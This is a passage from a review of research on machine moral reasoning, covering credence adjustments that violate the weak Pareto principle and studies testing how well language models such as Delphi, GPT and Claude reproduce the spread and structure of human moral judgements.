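The division makes the credences for each action add up to 1. If there are several reasons, their numbers are multiplied together. A more cautious version replaces the product with the smallest value among these numbers and the original credence, so that other factors cannot offset one serious doubt.

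For the left-hand room, Szabo and Modgil set g to 0.1 for consequences and 1 for rules. The credence in consequences falls from 0.6 to 0.13 under the first method and to 0.2 under the second. The credences for the right-hand room stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The robot chooses to save the patient, but with the paper's scores it would have done so without any adjustment, by 1.2 to 0.6.

### When every theory prefers the losing action

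In other cases the adjustment changes the decision in a surprising way. Suppose two theories each have a credence of 0.5. Theory 1 gives action L a score of 10 and action R a score of 6, while theory 2 gives them 2 and 1. Both theories rank L above R, and the credence-weighted totals are 6 for L and 3.5 for R.

If theory 1 is unreliable for L, so that g is 0.1 there and 1 everywhere else, its credence for L becomes 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 0.09.

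| | Credence for L | Score of L | Credence for R | Score of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.09 | 10 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Theory 2 | 0.91 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | | 2.73 | | 3.5 |

R wins, although both theories still give L the higher score. The cautious version leads to the same choice, by 3.5 to 3.33.

This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the overall ranking to put L above R whenever every theory does. The violation is possible only because the credences differ between the two actions. If both actions had credences of 0.09 and 0.91, L would win by 2.73 to 1.45. L scores four points higher than R under theory 1 and one point higher under theory 2, so it would win with any shared credences.

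Different credences can reverse the order only if R scores higher under at least one theory than L does under another, as happens here with 6 and 2. If L scored 7 under theory 2, its total could never fall below 7, and R's could never exceed 6. Szabo and Modgil prove that whenever the scores overlap like this, some context will produce a violation under either version of their adjustment. The proof also covers other ways of combining theories that respond to credences similarly.

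Szabo and Modgil compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Their example is university admissions. Suppose one department admits 10% of women and 6% of men, while a more selective department admits 2% of women and 1% of men. If half the men apply to each department, 3.5% of men get in. If one woman in eleven applies to the first department and the rest apply to the second, 2.73% of women get in. Women therefore have a higher admission rate than men in each department but a lower one overall. The arithmetic is the same as in the table, with departments in place of theories.

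They conclude that the violation is "not problematic" and that ignoring context is the real mistake. The comparison supports this conclusion less well than they suggest. A woman who wants to know whether her sex puts her at a disadvantage should look at the figures for the department she is applying to, where women do better, not the combined figures. By the same reasoning, if L is better whichever theory is correct, it is hard to see how doubt about the theories could justify choosing R.

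The best defence of choosing R is that theory 1's score for L may be wrong. But then theory 1 may not rank L above R, and the theories may not agree. A machine could represent this doubt by adjusting that score and leaving the credences unchanged. Suppose there is a 10% chance that L deserves its 10 under theory 1 and a 90% chance that it deserves 0. Its expected score under theory 1 is then 1, and the totals are 1.5 for L and 3.5 for R. R still has the higher total, but theory 1 now ranks R first, so choosing it does not violate the principle.

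Lowering the credence can also have the opposite of the intended effect. If theory 2 gave L a score of 50 instead of 2, doubting theory 1's estimate would raise L's total from 30 to about 46, because theory 2 uses larger numbers. In Szabo and Modgil's example of a violation, both theories are equally unreliable for the left-hand room, so the penalties cancel and its total does not change. The robot switches to the other room only because the credences for that room have shifted.

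These problems are a stronger objection to the adjustment than to the principle, at least when the doubt is about facts, such as how long a blockade will last. This is less clear when the context makes a theory itself seem unsuitable, as when someone applies a rule to a situation its writers never imagined, because there may be no corrected score to use. Szabo and Modgil do not claim that people adjust their credences in either of these ways, or that machines should.

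## Language models as predictors of moral judgement

Kim and colleagues' model needs a count of the characters in a scenario, and the removal test needs an influence diagram, both of which someone has to prepare by hand. A language model can use the written story that participants read, so researchers no longer have to decide in advance which features matter. But it is much harder to find out which features affect a language model's judgements.

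### From a story to a probability

A language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and calculates a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Researchers can turn this into a moral verdict by stopping the passage just before the verdict and comparing two possible continuations. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, give the example "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which could continue with "justified" or "wrong". Suppose a model gives "justified" a probability of 0.12 and "wrong" a probability of 0.04. If we ignore all other words, the probability of approval is:

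P(approve) = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04) = 0.75

The network gets these probabilities from a score for each word. If z₁ is the score for "justified" and z₂ the score for "wrong", the same result comes from:

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂)))

This is the sigmoid rule that Kim and colleagues use, but applied to a difference in scores instead of a difference in utility. They calculate the utility difference as a weighted sum of 18 hand-chosen features, whereas a language model calculates the score difference from every word of the story, often with billions of parameters.

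Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary by dividing the model's scores before they become probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the 0.75 probability of "justified" unchanged, while at a temperature of 0 the model would answer "justified" every time. Counting also works when a model writes out its reasoning before answering.

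The switch and loop cases have the same outcomes but different descriptions, so a language model can give them different probabilities without anyone adding a feature for harm as a means. It can also respond to framing, as people do, because the wording is part of its input. Like any other choice probability, its output has to be interpreted, since it could reflect disagreement, inconsistency or uncertainty.

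### Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi, a language model trained specifically to predict moral judgements. Given a short description such as "killing a bear", Delphi outputs a verdict such as "it's wrong". The verdict changes to "it's ok" for "killing a bear to save a child", and returns to "it's wrong" for "killing a bear to please a child". A table of features could match these verdicts only if someone had thought to include the reason for killing an animal. However, the examples do not test the distinction between means and side effects, because saving a child and pleasing one are different outcomes.

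Delphi was trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers, most of them educated white Americans. In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi's answers matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of new examples. GPT-3 and GPT-4, general-purpose models that have since been superseded, scored 60.2% and 79.5%.

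The comparison overstates Delphi's advantage, because Delphi had been trained on a huge number of labels from the same collection. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples. A few examples could hardly teach a model much about morality, so part of the original gap probably arose because GPT-3 had not been shown how the crowdworkers answered.

Delphi's public demonstration received over four million queries, and some of the answers were much worse than its test scores would suggest. The test examples came from the same collection as the training data, but visitors could type anything. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi's output was "wasteful" for spending 15 billion dollars on one's children's Christmas presents and "okay" for spending 15 million. Visitors also found it fairly easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers.

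The main criticism of Delphi concerns its aim as well as its mistakes. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that modelling ethics by averaging individual judgements leads to contradictions, and that Delphi can only approximate the judgements of the population it learned from. On this view, ethics is a social activity rather than a set of questions with correct answers.

Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is descriptive and that they publish its judgements without necessarily endorsing them. They compare their method to Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for patterns in many people's judgements of many cases. Rawls later added that principles of justice should correct those patterns where people share a prejudice. Jiang and colleagues likewise recommend combining learned judgements with rules imposed from above, and tested two ways of doing this.

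The reply answers the charge that Delphi claims to know right from wrong, but it is weaker against the point about averaging. A verdict of "it's okay" doesn't show whether 95% or 55% of people would agree, so it is incomplete even as a description. The 2025 abstract specifies "US participants", which largely concedes the criticism about whose judgements Delphi predicts.

### Matching the split as well as the majority

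Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested whether language models can reproduce the whole range of opinion. They measured distributional alignment, which is how closely a model's spread of judgements on a scenario matches the spread among people.

Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where users describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Language models were probably trained on many of the forum's older posts, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each collected post in neutral language. They then asked GPT-4o-mini three times whether the retelling seemed to come from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% of posts for which it never answered yes. The resulting Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma.

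For each dilemma, they asked a model for as many judgements as there were human ones and calculated:

gap = |share of people answering "acceptable" − share of model answers that were "acceptable"|

If 18 of 32 people judge an action acceptable and 29 of a model's 32 answers are "acceptable", the majority verdict is the same, but the shares are 0.56 and 0.91, a gap of 0.34.

| Model | Average gap |
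|---|---|
| Council of all ten models | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.25 |
| Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B, Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.33 |
| DBRX Instruct | 0.34 |

These averages are less impressive than they look. The dilemmas divide almost equally into five bands of consensus, from 50–60% agreement to 90–100%, so the average majority is about 75%. A model would therefore have an average gap of about 0.25 if it always gave the majority verdict, or if it ignored the dilemma and answered "acceptable" exactly half the time.

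The models matched people well where at least 90% of people agreed. Where people split almost evenly, the gap was about 0.3 for the council and 0.34 for the GPT models. The GPT models often gave the same verdict, usually "acceptable", nearly every time. Asking the models to answer as Reddit users of a particular age and gender did not help, but raising GPT-4o-mini's temperature from 0, where its answers hardly vary, to 1 reduced its average gap from 0.34 to 0.25.

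Some of the gap may arise because people judged the original posts, while the models judged GPT-4o-mini's retellings, which could have lost details that influenced people's judgements.

Models also gave less varied reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues used an automatic classifier to find the values mentioned in people's and models' explanations, and grouped them into 60 types. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. The two lists shared nine values, but autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and only 5.5% of people's. Part of this difference could be stylistic, because language models tend to write more uniformly than Reddit users.

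The proposed remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, adds a different set of values to the prompt each time. For each topic, such as family or work, the method estimates how often people mention each value:

G(topic) ~ Dirichlet(10 × G₀)

G₀ is the frequency of each value across all topics. A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over sets of proportions, and the parameter 10 controls how closely each topic follows G₀. The method draws one profile per human judgement, so a dilemma with 32 judgements gets 32 profiles. One prompt might emphasise honesty and care, and the next freedom. The average gap fell from 22 percentage points to 8, and in the most divided dilemmas from 31 to 5. The share of the top ten values fell to 51.3%.

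The 5-point figure is surprisingly low. A model with exactly the right probability that gave 32 independent answers would miss an even split by about 7 points on average, by chance alone. Russo and colleagues also calculated G₀ from all the human explanations in the dataset, so the method used some information from the test dilemmas. The remedy clearly makes answers more varied, but it needs to be tested on dilemmas from another source.

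All the human judgements come from one forum, r/AmITheAsshole, and Russo and colleagues acknowledge that its users may not represent the wider population. A model with a perfect score could predict the judgements of people who comment there, but not necessarily those of other people.

Newer models may do better, but agreement with a single verdict cannot show whether they do. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports that models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 matched people's intuitive votes on 62% to 88% of dilemmas. A model could match the votes on 88% of dilemmas and still give the same answer every time to a question that divides people.

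### Choosing between kidney patients

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, found similarly uniform answers when models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. Each model judged the same 14 pairs 60 times. Among people, 17.3% of choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, the most uniform model, and 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the least. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell in between.

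Asking one model 60 times may be more like asking one person 60 times than asking 60 people. In Boerstler and colleagues' study, people who judged the same pair repeatedly also usually gave the same answer. Uniform answers are therefore a fault if the model is meant to represent a population, but not necessarily if it is meant to represent one person.

A model's answers can also differ consistently from people's. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, favoured patients with fewer dependents, while most people favoured those with more. Dickerson and colleagues also gave the models the option of a coin flip. The models rarely chose it, although people often express indecision when they can. Further training on a small number of human decisions improved both the models' choices and their use of the coin flip, but did not fully reproduce the pattern of human indecision.

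In a later experiment, models chose between kidney patients at random more often than people did. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. In each scenario, two patients needed the same kidney, and one patient's behaviour, such as heavy drinking, might have contributed to their illness. Models and people held that patient almost equally responsible for the behaviour, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But most people gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models mostly chose at random. Extended reasoning brought the models' responsibility ratings closer to people's but, if anything, made random allocation more common.

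The two studies used different models and different questions, so they do not show that newer models are more indecisive. In the second study, choosing at random could reflect a judgement about fairness, since the models also agreed that allocating by past behaviour would be unfair. A model can therefore predict how people assign responsibility but fail to predict what they decide.

### Means and side effects in plain text

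Neither the Reddit dilemmas nor the kidney choices compare harm as a means with harm as a side effect. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, made this comparison directly. They used GPT-4 to write 50 scenarios, each with eight versions. The versions combine three contrasts:

- the harm is a means or a side effect
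- the harm is avoidable, or would happen anyway
- the agent causes the harm or fails to prevent it

One study tested ten scenarios on 100 people and two language models, GPT-4-0613 and Claude 2.1, which newer models have since replaced. The people rated how permissible the action was and how much the agent intended the harm.

| Contrast in people's ratings | Permissibility (95% interval) | Intention (95% interval) |
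|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Avoidable minus unavoidable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Action minus omission | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

People judged harm to be more intended and slightly less permissible when it was a means to an end. Both models showed the same pattern, and their ratings correlated positively with people's. Fränken and colleagues report no clear effect of action versus omission. However, their interval for the difference in permissibility excludes zero, and the difference is in the opposite direction from what they predicted.

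The scenarios may not have tested the distinction properly. In one of the "means" versions, an architect called Noor renovates a park, temporarily depriving residents of a place they love "as a means to improve some of the park's facilities". But the renovation would work just as well if nobody wanted to use the park, so by Thomson's test the residents' loss is a side effect. Mislabelling like this could help explain the small effect. GPT-4 also failed to distinguish means from side effects reliably when it wrote both versions at once, so Fränken and colleagues had to generate them separately and check them.

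Another problem is that when a story explicitly labels a harm as a means, a model can lower its rating because of that label, without working out what the plan depends on. People can take the same shortcut, but their judgements have reflected the distinction in many other experiments where the story does not name it.

A more recent test used the standard trolley cases. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, asked five models about 100 scenarios, three times each. The table shows each model's majority verdict with reasoning switched off or, for Gemini, at its lowest setting.

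| Model | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Permissible | Not permissible | Not permissible |
| GPT-5.5 | Permissible | Not permissible | Not permissible |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Permissible | Permissible | Not permissible |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Permissible | Permissible | Not permissible |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |

The number of models that approve falls from five to three to one across the three cases, the same order of approval found among people in all 42 countries. But this order can arise without any single model distinguishing all three cases. The verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 would follow from a rule against harming someone as a means, the verdicts of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B from a rule against pushing people, and the verdicts of Gemini 3 Flash from counting lives. Majority verdicts can also hide smaller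 differences. If a model approved of the switch case with a probability of 0.95 and the loop case with a probability of 0.7, its majority verdict would usually be the same for both.

Madur did not collect human judgements of these scenarios, and notes that the models had almost certainly seen the classic trolley cases in training. A model could give all three verdicts correctly by repeating what philosophers and psychologists have written about these cases. For example, GPT-5.5 justified flipping the switch partly by contrasting the worker's role with "some other trolley variants", although the scenario mentioned none.

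*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) raises a related concern that prompts beginning "You know the Trolley Problem" may produce a trained default answer instead of reasoning about the choice. The study therefore also used a version that describes the tracks and the people without naming the problem. The story is still familiar, so a better test would use an unfamiliar one in which the victim's role changes, the outcome stays the same and no word such as "means" reveals the answer. Researchers would also need to present the same stories to people.

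### Reasons and priorities

The explanations that models write might seem to offer a way around this problem, but they depend on when a model gives them. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, used 640 scenarios in the style of the Moral Machine. Their models included GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 3 27B, along with smaller versions from the same companies. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted each reason into one of 16 types, half of them consequentialist and half deontological. Samway and colleagues then calculated:

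gap = share of consequentialist reasons − share of deontological reasons

If an explanation contains one consequentialist reason and three deontological ones, the gap between the two shares is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. The models leaned towards deontological reasons when they reasoned before choosing, and towards consequentialist reasons when they explained their choice afterwards. The explanation a model gives after a verdict is therefore a poor guide to the reasoning it would write beforehand.

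The category "deontological" here includes obeying the law, protecting the vulnerable and choosing at random, but not refusing to use someone as a means. The Moral Machine's scenarios never vary whether someone is used as a means, so a strongly deontological score would not show that a model is sensitive to this factor.

Madur found that the theory a model named as the basis for its verdict was also less stable than the verdict itself. Switching on more reasoning changed the verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and in up to 9% for Qwen3.5-397B. It changed the named theory in 9% to 19% of scenarios, depending on the model.

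Instead of asking a model for its principles, researchers can give it some and see whether its choices change. Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, did this with 90 dilemmas and four ranked lists of rules. One list puts avoiding direct harm to humans above minimising the number of humans harmed, while another cares only about minimising harm, to humans first, then animals, then robots. The score is a weighted average of how well a model's choices satisfy each rule:

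score = (w₁ × M₁ + w₂ × M₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

M₁ measures how well the choices satisfy the most important rule, from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, the lowest rule has a weight of 1 and each higher rule's weight is one more than the total weight of the rules below it, so two rules have weights of 2 and 1. Suppose that in the footbridge case, refusing to push fully satisfies the rule against direct harm and fully violates the rule about numbers, while pushing does the reverse. A model that always refuses scores (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 3 = 0.67, and one that always pushes scores 0.33.

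Without instructions, nine of the ten models tended to avoid direct harm even when this increased total harm. The models were fairly small:

- Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3n E4B
- Mistral Small 24B and Mistral Nemo
- GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B
- Nemotron Nano 9B and Command-R 7B

All the models responded to the instructions to some extent, as others did when researchers told them to simulate a negotiation. But several did not consistently follow the ranking. Gemma 4 26B had the highest average score with instructions (0.92) and Command-R 7B the lowest (0.84).

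Singh and colleagues counted every refusal or unreadable answer as a decision to do nothing. In a case like the footbridge, doing nothing also avoids direct harm, so some of the apparent preference could come from models that failed to answer. The benchmark measures whether a model can apply a given set of priorities, which would be useful for predicting the judgements of people who hold them. It uses no human judgements and does not show which people hold those priorities.

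### Moral content or cue words

A model could give the right verdict because it has inferred something about the action or because it has associated certain words with certain answers. Liga and colleagues looked for evidence inside 14 small models with public parameters. They used Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B and 14B), Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2B, and tested a base version of each and another trained to follow instructions.

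They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by only a few words and kept the 227 pairs that five human raters classified as intended. In a moral pair, one phrase might describe comforting a crying child and the other mocking the child. Other pairs involve a different standard, such as good manners or prudence, or describe something good or bad without judging anyone's conduct. Each pair appeared with and without the word "morally" at the end.

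The method relies on attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier words. Liga and colleagues copied a head's output from one phrase in a pair to the other and measured how much the model's answer changed. They had already found ten heads in each model that influenced moral answers. If those heads were specific to morality, they should account for a larger share of the total effect in moral pairs than in pairs about manners or prudence.

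The components' share was no larger for moral pairs than for pairs about other standards. The first share divided by the second was 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) with the word "morally" and 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) without it. The models seem to use largely the same components to judge a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut.

Removing the same heads also reduced the difference between the models' answers to acceptable and unacceptable scenarios in a set of 400 from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements. The reduction was 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% when ten random heads were removed. Since the heads were also needed when the prompt did not contain "morally", the verdicts cannot depend entirely on that word.

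Other apparent signs of moral understanding did turn out to be responses to cue words. Liga and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. The features that had seemed to identify moral content responded mostly to the word "morally". The models still contained some information about the kind of standard involved. When the researchers asked what each phrase was a matter of, the models' top answer matched the human raters' category 81% to 92% of the time. They also removed the internal signal for morality from eight models, and in seven of them the preference for the better phrase in moral pairs weakened by 2% to 11%.

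The largest model has 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger systems. None of the pairs contrasts a means with a side effect, but the method could be adapted to do so. Researchers could write two versions of the loop case, with and without a heavy weight behind the victim, and copy the model's internal activity from one to the other. If the model infers what stops the trolley, the components that carry this information should also change its verdict in an unfamiliar story with the same causal structure, but they probably would not if it has only learned an association with trolley cases.
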